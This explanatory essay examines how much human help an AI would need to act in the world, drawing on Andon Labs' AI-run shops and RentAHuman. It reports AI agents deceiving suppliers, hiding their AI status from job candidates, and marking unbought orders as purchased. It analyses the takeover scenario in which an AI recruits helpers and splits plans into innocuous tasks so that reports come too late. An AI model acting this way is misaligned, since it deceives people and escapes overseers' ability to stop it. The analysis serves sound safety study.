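# How much human help an advanced AI would need to act in the world, and whether one person could be enough

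## What a computer program needs people for

How much human help an advanced AI would need is a question in AI safety, the study of how AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it. An AI is software with no body and no legal status, running on computers that people own and supply with power. It can act beyond its own computer only through people or through machines that people maintain. This dependence matters most in the debate over AI takeover, in which AI systems would gain control over society's main decisions against the wishes of humans. Some people find a takeover far-fetched because humans could stop helping. Others think a capable AI would need so few helpers that it could easily find them. These views are hard to judge without first asking what the help consists of, since it could include both signing a lease and working a night shift in a chip factory.

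### What AI agents can do on a computer

The AI systems that matter here are agents. Loosemore's *Know Your Agent* (2026), a briefing for people who run public services, describes an agent as software that takes a job in plain English and does it, whether that means finding, booking, buying or appealing on its user's behalf. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the notes to a survey of 30 agents on the market at the end of 2025, gives a stricter definition. It requires an agent to work with little human oversight, plan its own way to a complex goal, handle vague instructions and new tasks, and be able to change things through software tools as well as read them. A chatbot that only answers questions does not meet the last requirement. As of December 2026, ordinary subscribers can have an agent. OpenAI sells one called a dot, which has its own computer and works in whatever apps the user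 connects. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) describes a test by the journalist Casey Newton, whose dot turned down a radio request that clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer, and helped fill in an insurance form by finding the lease, researching city websites and checking budget documents.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures agents by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled human. It updated its figures in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The gains are largest where a computer can check the answer, as in coding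 and mathematics. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs good enough to use. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Getting something done in the world tends to be open-ended work, where the gains have been smaller.

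A startup called Andon Labs puts AI agents in charge of small real businesses to see what happens. It began with a vending machine in the offices of the AI company Anthropic, and by the spring of 2026 it had a shop in San Francisco, run by an agent named Luna, and a café in Stockholm, run by one named Mona. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes how Mona hired a barista by posting the listing, screening the résumés, interviewing candidates by phone and making the offer. The co-founder Lukas Petersson says these businesses have no human decision-makers, but people still work in them, and their jobs suggest what an AI agent needs humans for.

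### Five things people supply

**Physical action.** Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that Mona handles nearly everything at the café, from hiring to stock, except physically making and serving the coffee, which people do. People also have to notice what is in the room. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post that quotes Andon Labs' own account, writes that the agent ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, a problem anyone standing in the kitchen would have noticed. When the staff objected, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode.

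**Legal identity and signature.** A landlord wants a tenant whom a court can hold to the lease. Andon Labs signed the three-year lease on the San Francisco shop and then handed the shop to the agent, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. Andon Labs also employs the shop's two full-time workers, whatever part the agent played in choosing them. In Stockholm, the agent submitted an application for outdoor seating to the police by itself, but on a website that did not require BankID, the digital identity Swedes use to sign things online. It also emailed city regulators in the names of two employees, as PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports. An agent can therefore use an identity without asking, but that identity must still belong to somebody.

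**Access and permission.** In *Ukens notater #91* (weekly notes), Norwegian blogger Staugaard (2026) describes using an agent for all online shopping. The agent compares prices, checks loyalty schemes for discounts and fills in the checkout page. On its first purchase it got stuck at Norway's version of BankID, which Staugaard would not hand over. Staugaard now approves the payment requests by phone.

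The user's permission may not be enough, either. American banks have been blocking outside agents from customers' accounts even when the customer supplied the login details, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* (2026). Agents can also gain access without permission. The AI Agent Index found that browser agents often ignore the file where a site's owner lists what bots should leave alone, and that developers built some of these agents to get past anti-bot systems.

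An AI needs people to maintain the hardware it depends on. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, gives the examples of a worker who climbs a telephone pole to replace a fibre-optic cable and one who works nights in a chip factory because machines occasionally need fixing. People also run the power plants and mine the quartz that is made into silicon. Most of these workers never deal with an AI about their work, and they may not think of themselves as helping one.

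Somebody also has to pay them, and the agent running the Stockholm café does not yet cover its own costs. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) found in November that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the bill for running the agent equals or exceeds the takings.

**The obedience of others.** A program that gives orders needs people to follow them. When a worker at the San Francisco shop arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, the agent issued repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). The dismissal took effect because the company supported the agent's decision.

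Obedience overlaps with physical action, since a barista who makes coffee on Mona's instructions supplies both. But people can also obey the AI without doing physical work for it, as a tenant does by moving out when told to, or an official by letting a decision stand. Running a café requires little obedience of this kind, but ruling a country depends mostly on it.

### Who counts as a helper, and why they help

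A *human intermediary* is a person through whom an AI's output has an effect in the world, whether or not that person knows the purpose. The definition is deliberately broad and includes the baristas, the supplier who shipped the café 6,000 napkins, and the police officer who asked for revisions to Mona's seating plan, which was a drawing of a street the agent had never seen. Willison objects to the experiment because suppliers and police spent their time on it without agreeing to take part.

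*Human cooperation* is any human act that an AI's plan depends on. The extreme case is the *single human interface*, in which an AI can reach the world only through one person, such as the operator who reads the screen of a computer with no network connection. Today's agents are far less confined, since they send email and make phone calls, but the case is still useful for finding out how little contact would be enough. A single point of contact can still lead to many helpers. The operator can hire a builder, who can hire a crew, and all of them are then human intermediaries.

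Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, say an AI could get people to help by asking, paying, tricking or blackmailing them. They list these methods in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Asking gets *willing* cooperation. Their example is the crowd of users who demanded the return of GPT-4o, a chatbot model with a habit of flattery, after OpenAI switched it off. The model had made no effort to recruit anyone. (Wanting a product back is some way short of running errands for it, so the example shows attachment better than it shows service.)

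The barista's cooperation is *paid*. *Deceived* cooperation has occurred more than once in Andon Labs' trials. Daily Sabah reports that in a vending-machine simulation, an earlier agent misled suppliers about competitors' prices to gain leverage and promised customers refunds it never made. In the real San Francisco shop, the agent did not tell some job candidates that it was an AI because it judged that doing so would hurt its chances of hiring them.

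*Coerced* cooperation comes from threats. Most threats require a second person to carry them out, as when a crime boss gives orders from prison. Blackmail is an exception, because publishing a secret takes only an internet connection.

Yudkowsky and Soares leave out a further kind of cooperation, which may be the most common. People give *habitual* cooperation when a request looks like all the others they receive. A clerk processes a form because that is the clerk's job, and a shopper taps "approve" for the fortieth time that month, without either of them deciding to help an AI. Over years, such habits are one route to gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence step by step without any sudden seizure of power.

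One plan can draw on several kinds of helper. Opening the San Francisco shop took a company willing to sign the lease, workers who came for the wages, and candidates who did not know an AI was interviewing them. A candidate who took the job without finding out would be both paid and deceived. This mix complicates the idea that people could just stop helping. Willing helpers can stop if they dislike where things are going, but deceived ones first have to discover the deception, and habitual ones have to notice that they are helping.

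### Three different counts

Suppose an AI's goal is to get a warehouse built on the edge of a town and keep it open. The question of how many people it needs can be understood in at least three ways, each with a different answer.

*People needed to begin* are the fewest people through whom the AI could start to act outside its computer. For the warehouse, somebody has to buy or rent the land, open a bank account and sign with a builder. After that, the crew, the concrete supplier and the building inspector do their usual work for their usual pay. They are all human intermediaries, and the warehouse can't be built without them, but the AI does not have to find and persuade each of them. Two people who agree on all of this could still disagree about whether the warehouse took one helper or two hundred, because one counts the crew and the other doesn't.

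*People needed to hold power* are the fewest people whose obedience a ruler, human or AI, needs in order to control the rest. As long as nobody objects to the warehouse, this number hardly matters, because the police protect the building as they would any other and the AI controls no one. But if the town council ordered the warehouse shut, or the person who signed for the land wanted to sell, the AI could keep it open only with guards who turned the officials away, or police who declined to enforce the order, and probably clerks who went on renewing the permits. Signing for the land takes one person an afternoon, but these people would have to keep obeying indefinitely, while their neighbours gave them reasons to quit.

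*People needed for upkeep* are the fewest people whose work keeps a given population of AI systems powered, repaired and supplied with chips. People who maintain the warehouse, for example by fixing its roof or forklifts, belong to the project instead. The AI's computers may be on another continent, and the technicians who maintain them may never hear of the warehouse. If everyone doing this upkeep stopped work, the AI would stop running.

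The number of people needed also depends on how many copies of the AI have to be run and what the workers have to know. Cotra asks whether they would need specialised expertise, or whether the AI could supply the knowledge and simply direct them. Lee adds that the work is spread across different places, so if some material comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. Cotra calls AI systems that need no people "self-sufficient", meaning that they could survive and multiply if every human died.

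Answering one of these questions does very little to answer the others. Even if a single volunteer could get the warehouse started, there might be nobody willing to defend it against the town. Needing the large workforce behind a chip factory doesn't stop the AI from starting, because those people are already doing their jobs for reasons unrelated to the AI. It becomes an obstacle if the AI's plans would drive them away or kill them.

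### What moves the numbers

The number of people an AI needs depends on how capable it is. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 journalists at *Fortune* sent requests to an AI purchasing agent from Andon Labs. It lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they were not, and then ordered everything the night before. Lichtenberg reports that the goods barely arrived in time. An agent like that needs people to catch its mistakes, and a more capable one would need fewer. But greater capability would not give an agent any more right to sign a lease, though it may make the agent better at finding someone who will.

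How much help an AI needs also depends on its goal. Petersson thinks AI can already run a vending-machine business, and could run something like Walmart in two years and health care in five, with the differences due to regulation and how unpredictable the physical work is. He sells this sort of thing, so his dates deserve some caution, but the order seems right. The warehouse is a modest goal. To govern the town, an AI would need many more people to go along with it.

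How much help an AI needs also depends on whether anyone is trying to stop it. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post in the voice of the San Francisco shop's agent, describes the agent making dozens of decisions a day and turning to a human "Board" when it runs into broken tools or missing capabilities. That setting is about as friendly as an AI could have, because the people with the legal powers want the experiment to go on. Loosemore's recommendations would make for a much less friendly one. Organisations that expect to deal with agents would check who sent the agent and what that person allowed before any consequential step, and would ask the person again before anything unusual or irreversible. If organisations across a town made these checks, the AI with the warehouse would need its signatory to keep approving its actions long after the first signature.

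## The argument that one person is enough to begin

Several of the writers who worry most about AI takeover think one person would be enough for an AI to begin. They argue that an AI with a single way of reaching the outside world could use it to find everyone else it needs, so limiting whom it talks to would probably not contain it. They agree that it would eventually need more people, since one person couldn't put up a warehouse, let alone govern a town. Most of their examples date from before anyone could buy an AI agent, and though some now look odd, others are more convincing than they were at the time.

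### How the argument developed

An early version of this argument is a scenario by Yudkowsky. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, quoted it in *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* (2014), a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that Yudkowsky helped to found. The AI in the scenario can't do physical work, so it looks online for one human whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into doing some. Everyone else in the story, including the staff of a laboratory, is just doing a normal job.

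Grace wrote that any takeover needs some way for a program on a computer to gain control of a lot of physical resources. She asked readers for other routes besides this story that would be plausible with the technology normal scientists expected within fifteen years, or by 2029. She also welcomed partial routes, such as a way to take control of a self-driving car over the internet.

The blogger Scott Alexander gave a fuller version in *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), which he loosely adapted from a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Alexander considers the objection that although humans as a species dominate lions, a pack of lions would tear apart one human without tools, so a single AI might fare no better among humans. He replies that the AI, unlike that human, would have an entire civilisation to work through, because it could persuade people and use their computer networks.

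By 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares could point to real AI systems. The website of *If Anyone Builds It* compares an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison, and also mentions a language model that unintentionally caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of assistants with access to a laboratory.

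The examples differ, but they fit one argument with four premises:

1. People build AI in order to use what it produces, so somebody will act on its output.
2. One person with an internet connection can reach almost any market and a great many other people.
3. Some of those people will help, because the AI pays, persuades or deceives them.
4. A large plan divides into tasks that look ordinary, so the helpers don't have to know the plan.

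Idle Words' *Superintelligence*, a sceptic's talk from 2016, also goes through the wider case for superintelligent AI premise by premise. That case includes large claims about minds, such as the claim that thought arises from ordinary physics. The four premises above are more modest, and ordinary experience of people and markets is relevant to all of them.

### Somebody acts on the output

Alexander defends the first premise by imagining that researchers put a superintelligent AI in an airtight chamber deep underground, with no internet connection and only trained security experts to talk to. He calls the result "possibly safe but definitely useless". If the experts ask for a cure for cancer and the AI gives them one, people will mass-produce a chemical that the AI chose and inject it into millions of patients. An AI that can talk to only one person can therefore still have a wide effect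 on the world if that person passes on its answer and everyone else acts on it.

The cave story leaves out a few steps, though. The experts choose the question, and drug developers try a new chemical on cells, animals and a few volunteers before they give it to millions. People can also check some outputs completely. If a simple program can verify a mathematical proof, it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or why. It is much harder to check a hundred thousand lines of software, or advice on whom to promote. So the first premise is right that people will act on an AI's output, but how much influence this gives the AI depends on how often they act without checking.

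Alexander has another reply, which works even if the cave is perfectly secure. Twenty responsible teams might keep their AIs in caves, but a twenty-first might be a bit less responsible. If each of 21 teams independently has a 95% chance of keeping its AI sealed in, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.95^21, or about 34%. This reply changes the question from whether one AI could get out to whether every developer would keep theirs in. But it has held up much better than the cave scenario, since companies now deliberately connect their agents to email and shopping sites.

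### What one connection can reach

Alexander's example for the second premise is Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown person who posted the design for Bitcoin on a cryptography forum. Nakamoto kept a store of the currency, which came to be worth billions of dollars as other people adopted Bitcoin. Alexander thinks a superintelligent programmer with internet access should be able to do at least this much.

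People ran Nakamoto's software without knowing who Nakamoto was. The example does show that an anonymous person can become rich and recruit many strangers, at least when the strangers get something out of it.

The Nakamoto example is much weaker as a lower bound. Alexander picked one of the most successful forum posts ever made, after it had succeeded. Other people had designed digital currencies earlier and did not become billionaires. A superintelligent AI might do better than all of them, but the example was supposed to show this, so Alexander cannot assume it. Nakamoto's fortune also depended on everyone who bought the currency and kept the network running, and Alexander gives no case of Nakamoto spending it to get anything done in the world, which an AI would need to do.

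Access to a market also doesn't guarantee profit. Anyone can trade shares online, but the fastest trading firms pay to keep their machines next to the exchange's, so a newcomer with an ordinary connection starts at a disadvantage. At this stage, though, the AI needs only enough to pay one person for one job, which could be a few hundred dollars. The second premise is plausible if it claims only that the AI could earn that much, but it is doubtful if it claims the AI could earn a fortune.

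An AI might need nobody's help to begin if it could break into computers, since it would not have to ask for access. Alexander imagines the AI spreading copies of itself across the world's computers, and a commenter under Grace's request thought something similar was the most likely scenario. However, another commenter pointed to Stuxnet, malware that reportedly ruined a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Whoever released it could break the machines but could not use them to run their own nuclear programme. Hacking can give an AI reach, money and material for threats, but for most physical work it would still need people, or robots that could do it.

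### Whether anybody would help

Alexander warns against imagining AI as a brilliant engineer with no social skills. Persuasion is a skill like any other, he argues, and a superintelligent AI might understand the hopes and fears of everyone it negotiates with. His example is Hitler, who used oratory and other people's prejudices to take over a continent. He also raises the possibility of a sound that hypnotises whoever hears it. He admits that this seems silly, but adds that nuclear weapons would have seemed silly to lions. The lion comparison would support any claim about superintelligence equally well, so it can't help us decide which to believe.

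Hitler and the crime bosses already had organisations to command. Hitler spent years building a party before he ruled anything. A boss in prison gives orders to people he recruited and paid before his arrest, and who know that his friends punish traitors. These cases show that someone with an organisation can direct it from a distance, but the one-person argument needs to show how someone could get a first follower from inside a cell. The Halloween parade is a closer case because the people who came had no earlier tie to the AI, but a parade is free and fun, and attending one takes little effort.

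The closest thing to a direct test is a set of five role-plays that Yudkowsky discusses in *Shut up and do the impossible!*. He played an AI trying to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. He won the first two games, then one of the next three, which were played for stakes of up to $5,000.

An AI on the internet has an easier task than one that must persuade a particular gatekeeper, because if one person refuses, it can ask another. The third premise therefore doesn't require the AI to be especially persuasive, as long as it can ask enough people.

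### The odds of finding one helper

Suppose an AI approaches people one after another, and each has a probability *p* of helping. Each person refuses with probability 1 − *p*. If their decisions are independent, the chance that *n* people all refuse is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one helps is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose *p* is 1/1,000, so 999 of every 1,000 people refuse. Among 5,000 people, the chance of at least one helper is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3%, and the AI would find five on average. It would have a 50% chance of finding at least one after contacting 693 people and a 95% chance after about 3,000. A capable AI could write to that many people very quickly. This is probably the best reason to take the one-person argument seriously, because it holds even if nearly everyone is sensible.

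The figure of 1/1,000 is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. If *p* is one in a million, 5,000 approaches give a 0.5% chance of success. If we think the two values are equally likely, the overall chance is about 50%, and asking another 5,000 people would hardly raise it, because nearly all of the remaining doubt is about which value is right. The calculation also assumes that people respond independently, which is doubtful. If all 5,000 get a similar message with the same flaw, they may all turn it down for the same reason.

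The bigger omission is that people can do more than refuse. They can also tell someone. Let each person report the approach with probability *q*, and ignore it if they neither help nor report. People who ignore it don't affect the race between helping and reporting, so we only need to look at the first person who does one or the other. The chance that this person helps is:

*p* / (*p* + *q*)

If *p* is 1/1,000 and *q* is 1/100, this comes to 1/11, or about 9%. On average the AI would get one response or the other after 91 people. If it kept going until it found a helper, an average of ten people would report it first.

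So the same AI facing the same people has a 99.3% chance of finding a helper but only a 9% chance of finding one before anybody reports it. Approaching more people raises the first chance but not the second, which depends only on the ratio of *p* to *q*. For even odds of finding a helper before being reported, people would have to be as likely to help as to report. The requirement in Yudkowsky's early scenario, "at least one human", is very weak on its own, but it becomes much stronger if the AI must find that person before anyone reports it.

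### When a report matters

The 9% figure assumes that the first report stops the AI, but many reports stop nothing. Someone who gets a strange email may tell a friend or mark it as spam, and police who hear about it may have no reason to treat it differently from other strange emails people complain about. If only one report in ten leads to effective action, *q* in the formula falls from 1/100 to 1/1,000, and the AI's chance of success rises to 50%. If only one in a hundred does, its chance is 91%.

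Investigators might instead wait for a pattern. If they act only on the tenth report, the chance that a helper comes first is 1 − (10/11)^10, or about 61%. This assumes that all ten reports reach the same office and that somebody there connects them. Another commenter under Grace's request expected an AI to pose as thousands of people, running popular blogs, taking freelance jobs and sending advice to businesses as an investor. Complaints about these characters could look unrelated.

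Who receives the report probably matters more than the number of reports. The company that runs an AI could switch it off within an hour, if it can tell which copy sent the message and still controls that copy. The police can visit a helper, but they can't arrest the AI and might not know whose it was.

In the calculation, the AI approaches people one at a time, but it could instead send all 5,000 messages at once. It would then expect about five helpers and fifty reports, with almost no chance of going unreported. The plan would work only if a helper finished the job before anyone acted on the reports. That might be possible for a task that takes an afternoon, but it is a poor way to start something that has to stay secret for a year. One of Grace's commenters thought an AI that feared discovery would prefer to go slowly, making itself useful to people until its position was secure.

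### How ordinary tasks change the odds

What the AI asks for may matter more than how well it asks. Hardly anyone would help with something openly criminal, and many of those approached would report it. If the AI offers a normal wage for a dull, legal job, a fair number of people will say yes and almost nobody will report it, because there is nothing to report. The fourth premise matters here because a plan that would horrify anyone who saw all of it might consist of deliveries, rentals and paperwork that wouldn't bother any of the people doing them.

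The table gives the chance of finding a helper before anyone takes effective action, using made-up but not absurd values. The third column combines the chance that a person reports with the chance that somebody acts on the report.

| Request | Chance that a person helps | Chance that a person reports and someone acts | Chance that a helper comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly criminal | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.01% |
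| Suspicious, and every report leads to action | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 9% |
| Suspicious, and one report in a hundred leads to action | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| Ordinary paid job | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% |

For the ordinary job, the AI would also need to approach far fewer people: asking fifty would give it a 99.5% chance of finding a helper. AI agents already hire people online for such work, and the café in Stockholm found its barista through a normal job advertisement.

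People may also supply innocent explanations themselves. In the discussion under Grace's request, one commenter imagined that an AI had secretly invented Google's search engine and grown rich legally. Another asked whether an AI at the head of a company would really control it, since a chief executive can negotiate a merger but can't hire scientists and order them to make weapons for mass murder. The reply was that the AI could have Google buy up robot manufacturers without giving a reason, and outsiders would work hard to invent plausible ones. Both points seem right. The AI would have the large powers of a chief executive, but would lose them if it stepped too far outside the role.

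The fourth premise is still the weakest, because splitting up a plan makes mistakes harder to catch. A builder who doesn't know what a building is for can't point out that its doors are too narrow for that use. Mona's order of eggs for a café without a stove shows how much an AI can rely on people who understand the purpose of the work. If only the AI understands the plan, it has to catch every mistake itself, using reports from people who don't know what would count as a mistake.

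Some steps also stay suspicious however finely the AI divides them. Banks and suppliers of dangerous goods ask customers why they want something, because a harmful plan can look harmless in pieces. The premise is strong for a warehouse, where the whole plan is ordinary, but weaker for the plans that matter for takeover, which would alarm people who understood them.

The values of *p* and *q* also depend on how capable the AI is. Suppose that one person in 200 would help a fifth of the time and nobody else ever would. The average chance is still 1/1,000, but an AI that could identify the willing people would need to approach only 25 of them for a 99.6% chance of success. Finding a willing person may be easier than persuading an unwilling one, so Alexander's claim that AI could read people's hopes and fears is strongest when applied to choosing whom to approach.

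However, public awareness would make it harder for an AI to recruit help. If people had heard of AIs recruiting strangers for harmful purposes, more of them would report a suspicious offer. Some might also accept so they could find out what was going on, and an AI that mistook them for helpers would reveal what it needed.

### One person to start, not one in total

If the premises hold, an AI could start with one person. They don't establish how many people it would need later, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that they do. In *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, another page on their book's website, they guess that an AI could rely on human computers, industrial machines and laboratories for as long as it took to build something better, until it was completely self-sufficient. Until then it would also depend on the workers who keep all of this running, who aren't counted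 among the one or two assistants it has to recruit.

The AI's chance of success falls quickly if it needs several helpers who know they are doing something suspicious. With the earlier values of 1/1,000 and 1/100, the chance of finding three before the first report is (1/11)^3, or less than one in a thousand. Ordinary jobs are much safer for the AI, but the risk still adds up over many of them. At the odds in the last row of the table, the chance of filling 200 such jobs before any report leads to action is about 82%. An AI with other plans to fall back on could accept the remaining 18% risk, but it might seem rather high if discovery meant that people would switch the AI off for good.

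The AI would also need some helpers to stay. If someone who lent it a bank account had a 1% chance each week of quitting or telling somebody, they would have about a 59% chance of lasting a year. An employer can usually survive losing a member of staff, but an AI that could reach the world only through one person would lose everything it had outside its computer if that person left.

People who find it plausible that one person is enough and people who find it ridiculous disagree mostly about what happens after the first person helps. In Yudkowsky's early scenario, that person's help gives the AI a technology so powerful that it hardly needs people afterwards, so the number of helpers stays at one. In the warehouse case, each helper brings in others and the number keeps rising. We can't predict which to expect from the four premises, because they are the same in both cases. We would also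 need to know whether such a technology is possible and how soon an AI could develop it.

Several of Grace's readers thought the scenario assumed the answer. One called the request an invitation to tell scary stories, because it didn't specify the level of technology, the computing power the AI would need or what the AI wanted. Another offered a parody set in 1920, in which an AI does sums over the telephone faster than any human clerk, takes over the accounts of every large company and so conquers the world. Machines now do sums that fast, and none has conquered the world, partly because everyone got them. The parody is fair because, if the science in Yudkowsky's scenario becomes possible, other people and other AIs may have it too, and the first AI's advantage could be small or brief. But an AI agent, unlike a spreadsheet, chooses to some extent what to do with its results. Even an advantage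 of a few months could be enough if the AI used it before others caught up.

Holden Karnofsky, who has written at length about the risks of AI, describes a route that doesn't depend on a leap of this kind. His Cold Takes essay *AI could defeat all of us combined* considers AIs that are only about as capable as humans but exist in enormous numbers. He compares them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. Such numbers are plausible. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running at any one time in August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released it, although those copies were answering customers rather than working together.

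Karnofsky's route makes the first helper almost trivial to find, since a population of AI copies that large could approach a great many people at once and do all the desk work itself. But it also makes the total amount of human help harder to keep small, because more copies need more computers. *Limits of Superintelligence* (2016) argues that an AI able to grow without people would need complete control of mining, refining and manufacturing. An AI that took this route could begin with one person and still depend on the ordinary work of millions.

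## Paying people to do physical work for software

In theory, an AI that offers a normal wage for a dull, legal job should have little trouble finding helpers. In February 2026 two programmers, Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani, launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people to run errands. Hundreds of thousands of people signed up within weeks, but the only total the founders have given for finished jobs is a few thousand. Agents on the site seem to have had more trouble describing and checking the work than finding people willing to do it.

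### One errand, step by step

The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reports that one of the first jobs on the site was to pick up a registered parcel from a post office. Landes describes what seems to be the same job in *Rent-a-Human*. It paid $40 and drew 30 applicants, but nobody had done it two days later.

The agent starts by writing a listing that states the task, the place, the pay and the proof required. The errand can go wrong when the listing leaves out something that anyone who had done it before would know. American post offices generally hand a registered item only to the addressee or to someone with the addressee's written permission, so a stranger who turned up with only the listing would probably leave without the parcel. That may or may not be what happened here. The instructions have to be complete, but they don't have to make sense to the worker. *Hire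 a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a listing in Porto that offered €9 to anyone who would walk slowly in circles in front of the City Hall for ten minutes and film it. Someone did it, although the listing gave no reason.

Next the agent has to find a worker. On RentAHuman, it can search a directory by location and hourly rate and message one person, or post an open advertisement, which the site calls a bounty (Becher, 2026, *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*). Many people apply, so the hard part is choosing among strangers whose profiles may be inaccurate. Agents also make mistakes that a local employer wouldn't. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, Luna, the agent that runs Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan while working through the country menu on a contractors' website.

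To pay the worker, the agent puts the money in escrow, where neither side can spend it, and the site releases it once the agent approves the work. Somebody with a legal identity still has to be responsible for the account. The worker also needs a way to receive the money, which excludes some people. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) describes how its author, a lawyer, signed up from Iran and learned during registration that the site's bounties were not available there.

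The agent then has to check the result, usually from a photo, and deal with anything that went wrong. Reece Rogers, a journalist at *WIRED*, spent two days looking for work on the site soon after it opened and earned nothing. He took a job putting up flyers for 50 cents each, but the contact changed the meeting point while he was in a taxi, and the flyers weren't ready when he arrived. An agent also offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and then wrote to his work email, as The Decoder and Futurism both recount. The agent kept asking Rogers when a florist would have sent another driver.

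If each of these five steps goes right 90% of the time, the whole errand succeeds 59% of the time (0.9^5). If the agent notices every failure and starts again, it has a 93% chance of succeeding within three attempts. So an AI with time and money to spare can tolerate unreliable workers, as long as it can tell when something has failed. If it can't, it will carry on after a failed first attempt as though it had the parcel.

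### Checking work from a distance

In March 2026 an agent called Lobsty Klawfman hired a man in Puerto Vallarta, Mexico, to release a lobster into the sea for $270. He posted photographs, and the agent publicly told him off because they had agreed on video. The agent couldn't see photos or video, though it appeared to be supervising him, its anonymous operators told Wilkins in *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human Feel Like a*. The operators watched the footage, noticed that it missed the moment of release, and told the agent. The man later complained that nobody had paid him, while the operators said they had sent the money and blamed the site.

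Many agents can now examine images themselves, so that weakness is easy to fix. But a photo of a sealed parcel doesn't show what is inside, and a photo of a finished wall doesn't show whether the builder put steel in it. AI image generators have also made such photos easy to fake.

Employers on RentAHuman respond by asking for more proof. For *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) had two people independently read every listing that searches of the site returned on 31 May 2026, and a third person settled any doubts. Removing advertisements and other clutter left 779 real tasks. Employers asked for a photo in about 37% of these, video in 27%, something that identified the worker in 31% and proof of location in 11%. In about 19%, they wanted work or evidence on several separate occasions. YeckehZaare scored each listing from 0 to 5 by how much the employer asked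 the worker to reveal or do, and nearly half scored 5.

All of this takes up workers' time and reduces their privacy. YeckehZaare cites earlier experiments suggesting that workers may avoid tasks that require tracking. On RentAHuman, listings with higher scores attracted slightly fewer applications, but the difference disappeared after YeckehZaare accounted for how long each listing had been up.

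Workers can't check much about the employer either. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026), a study from the site's first month, describes how one of its authors applied for a job to follow an Instagram page, followed it, and sent a screenshot as proof. Nobody accepted the application or paid for the work, but whoever posted the job had already got the follow.

Undetected failures matter most in a plan with many parts. Suppose one worker in ten fakes a job and the agent catches half the fakes. Out of 100 jobs, it would accept 90 real ones and 5 fakes, so about 5% of the accepted jobs would be fake. If a plan needs 20 such jobs, the chance that all of them are real is (90/95)^20, about 34%.

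The agent could pay a second person to check each finished job in person. If one in ten of these inspectors also stays at home and reports that everything is fine, only one fake in every 200 jobs gets through, and the chance that all 20 jobs are real rises to about 90%. This requires nearly twice as many workers, and each inspector sees part of the plan and knows that somebody else's work is being checked. An AI with something to hide would be giving more people a reason to wonder what it was doing, though this wouldn't matter for a gift shop. The inspectors must also be independent of the workers, because the second report adds very little if both are using the same tricks to get paid for jobs they haven't done.

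### From sign-ups to finished work

The table collects the figures for RentAHuman during 2026. The company supplied all the sign-up numbers.

| Date | People signed up | Work on offer | Work finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February (Mehta and Deshkumar) | 539,000 | 303 listings, with places for 12,049 workers | 37 listings marked completed |
| 11 March (Becher) | over 590,000 | 11,300 "active bounties" | about 5,500 jobs, according to Tani |
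| 31 May (YeckehZaare) | no figure | 779 real tasks, of which employers had already cancelled 404 | no figure |
| July (JURIST) | over 776,000 | no figure | no figure |
| Late 2026 (company's home page) | over 787,000 | no figure | no figure |

The two figures for finished work are hard to reconcile. In February workers had filled fewer than 3% of the 12,049 places, and most of the listings marked completed had no recorded worker. Three weeks later Tani said workers had finished about 5,500 jobs. The company may have included jobs that its public pages no longer showed, or counted places rather than listings. A single listing could offer 500 people a dollar each to follow a social media account. The 11,300 "active bounties" in March are probably places too. Even if Tani's number is right, workers had finished less than one job for every hundred people who had signed up.

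Many of those people were probably never looking for regular work. Joining is free, and the JURIST author did it mostly out of curiosity. Landes reports that the site claimed more than 70,000 people in its first week, when only 83 profiles were visible. The early income may have come from account fees rather than errands. Y Combinator, which invested in the company, reports in its profile *RentAHuman* that revenue was $20,000 a month after two weeks. Becher reports that workers could buy a verified account for $9.99 a month, so about 2,000 workers could have produced all of that revenue.

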